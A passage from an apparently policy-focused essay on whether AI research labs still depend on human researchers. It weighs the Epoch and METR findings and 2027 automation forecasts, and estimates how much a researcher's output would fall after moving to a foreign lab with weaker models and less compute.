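Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper didn't match its result, and Fable 5 didn't match it even when Epoch gave it the paper's text. This looks a lot like the case of Collins's laser builders, who couldn't build a working laser from a written description.

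Epoch set a demanding standard by picking a human project that had succeeded. Most human projects fail, and an ordinary researcher with 3,000 chip-hours might well have done no better. The test also covered only one invention, and models have improved since.

METR measured how fast people work with AI, and Epoch measured what AI can do without them, so the two results are compatible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up. For now, AI probably makes good judgement more valuable and routine coding less so. Foreign labs would therefore want people who know which experiment to run next, and could leave more of the programming to AI.

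Forecasters disagree about how long human researchers will matter more than AI ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that in 2027 AI will be so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) replies that such forecasts rely on benchmarks. For tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, the lengths projected from METR's results are 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times those at Google.

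The 2027 forecast assumes no substantial slowdown. If the leading US labs stopped making their models more capable, they would also delay the point when AI replaced their staff. Human researchers would stay scarce for longer, and foreign labs would have more reason to recruit them.

### Losing access to the strongest models

Anyone who left a leading lab would lose access to its unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says labs have internal models more powerful than the public ones and run them with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The 10,000 figure is a loose guess, but the gap matters to a researcher who spends the day directing dozens of AI agents.

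Suppose AI assistance triples a researcher's output at a US lab but raises it by only 50 per cent at a foreign lab. By the same equation, moving there would cut their contribution to 68 per cent of its former level. If the foreign lab also had a tenth of the computing power per person, their contribution would fall to about 24 per cent. The lab would still gain whatever they remembered about methods it hadn't yet discovered.

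Researchers would lose less by moving to Paris, where they could still pay for the latest public models from American companies. In China they would mostly depend on local models, because Anthropic has refused since 2025 to serve Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. Moonshot's Kimi models are good enough for much everyday coding.

A slowdown would gradually shrink this disadvantage. The US labs' internal models would stop improving, or improve much more slowly, while foreign labs kept working on theirs. Two years into a halt, a Chinese lab might have models as good as those the researcher had left behind, although it would probably still have fewer chips to run them on.
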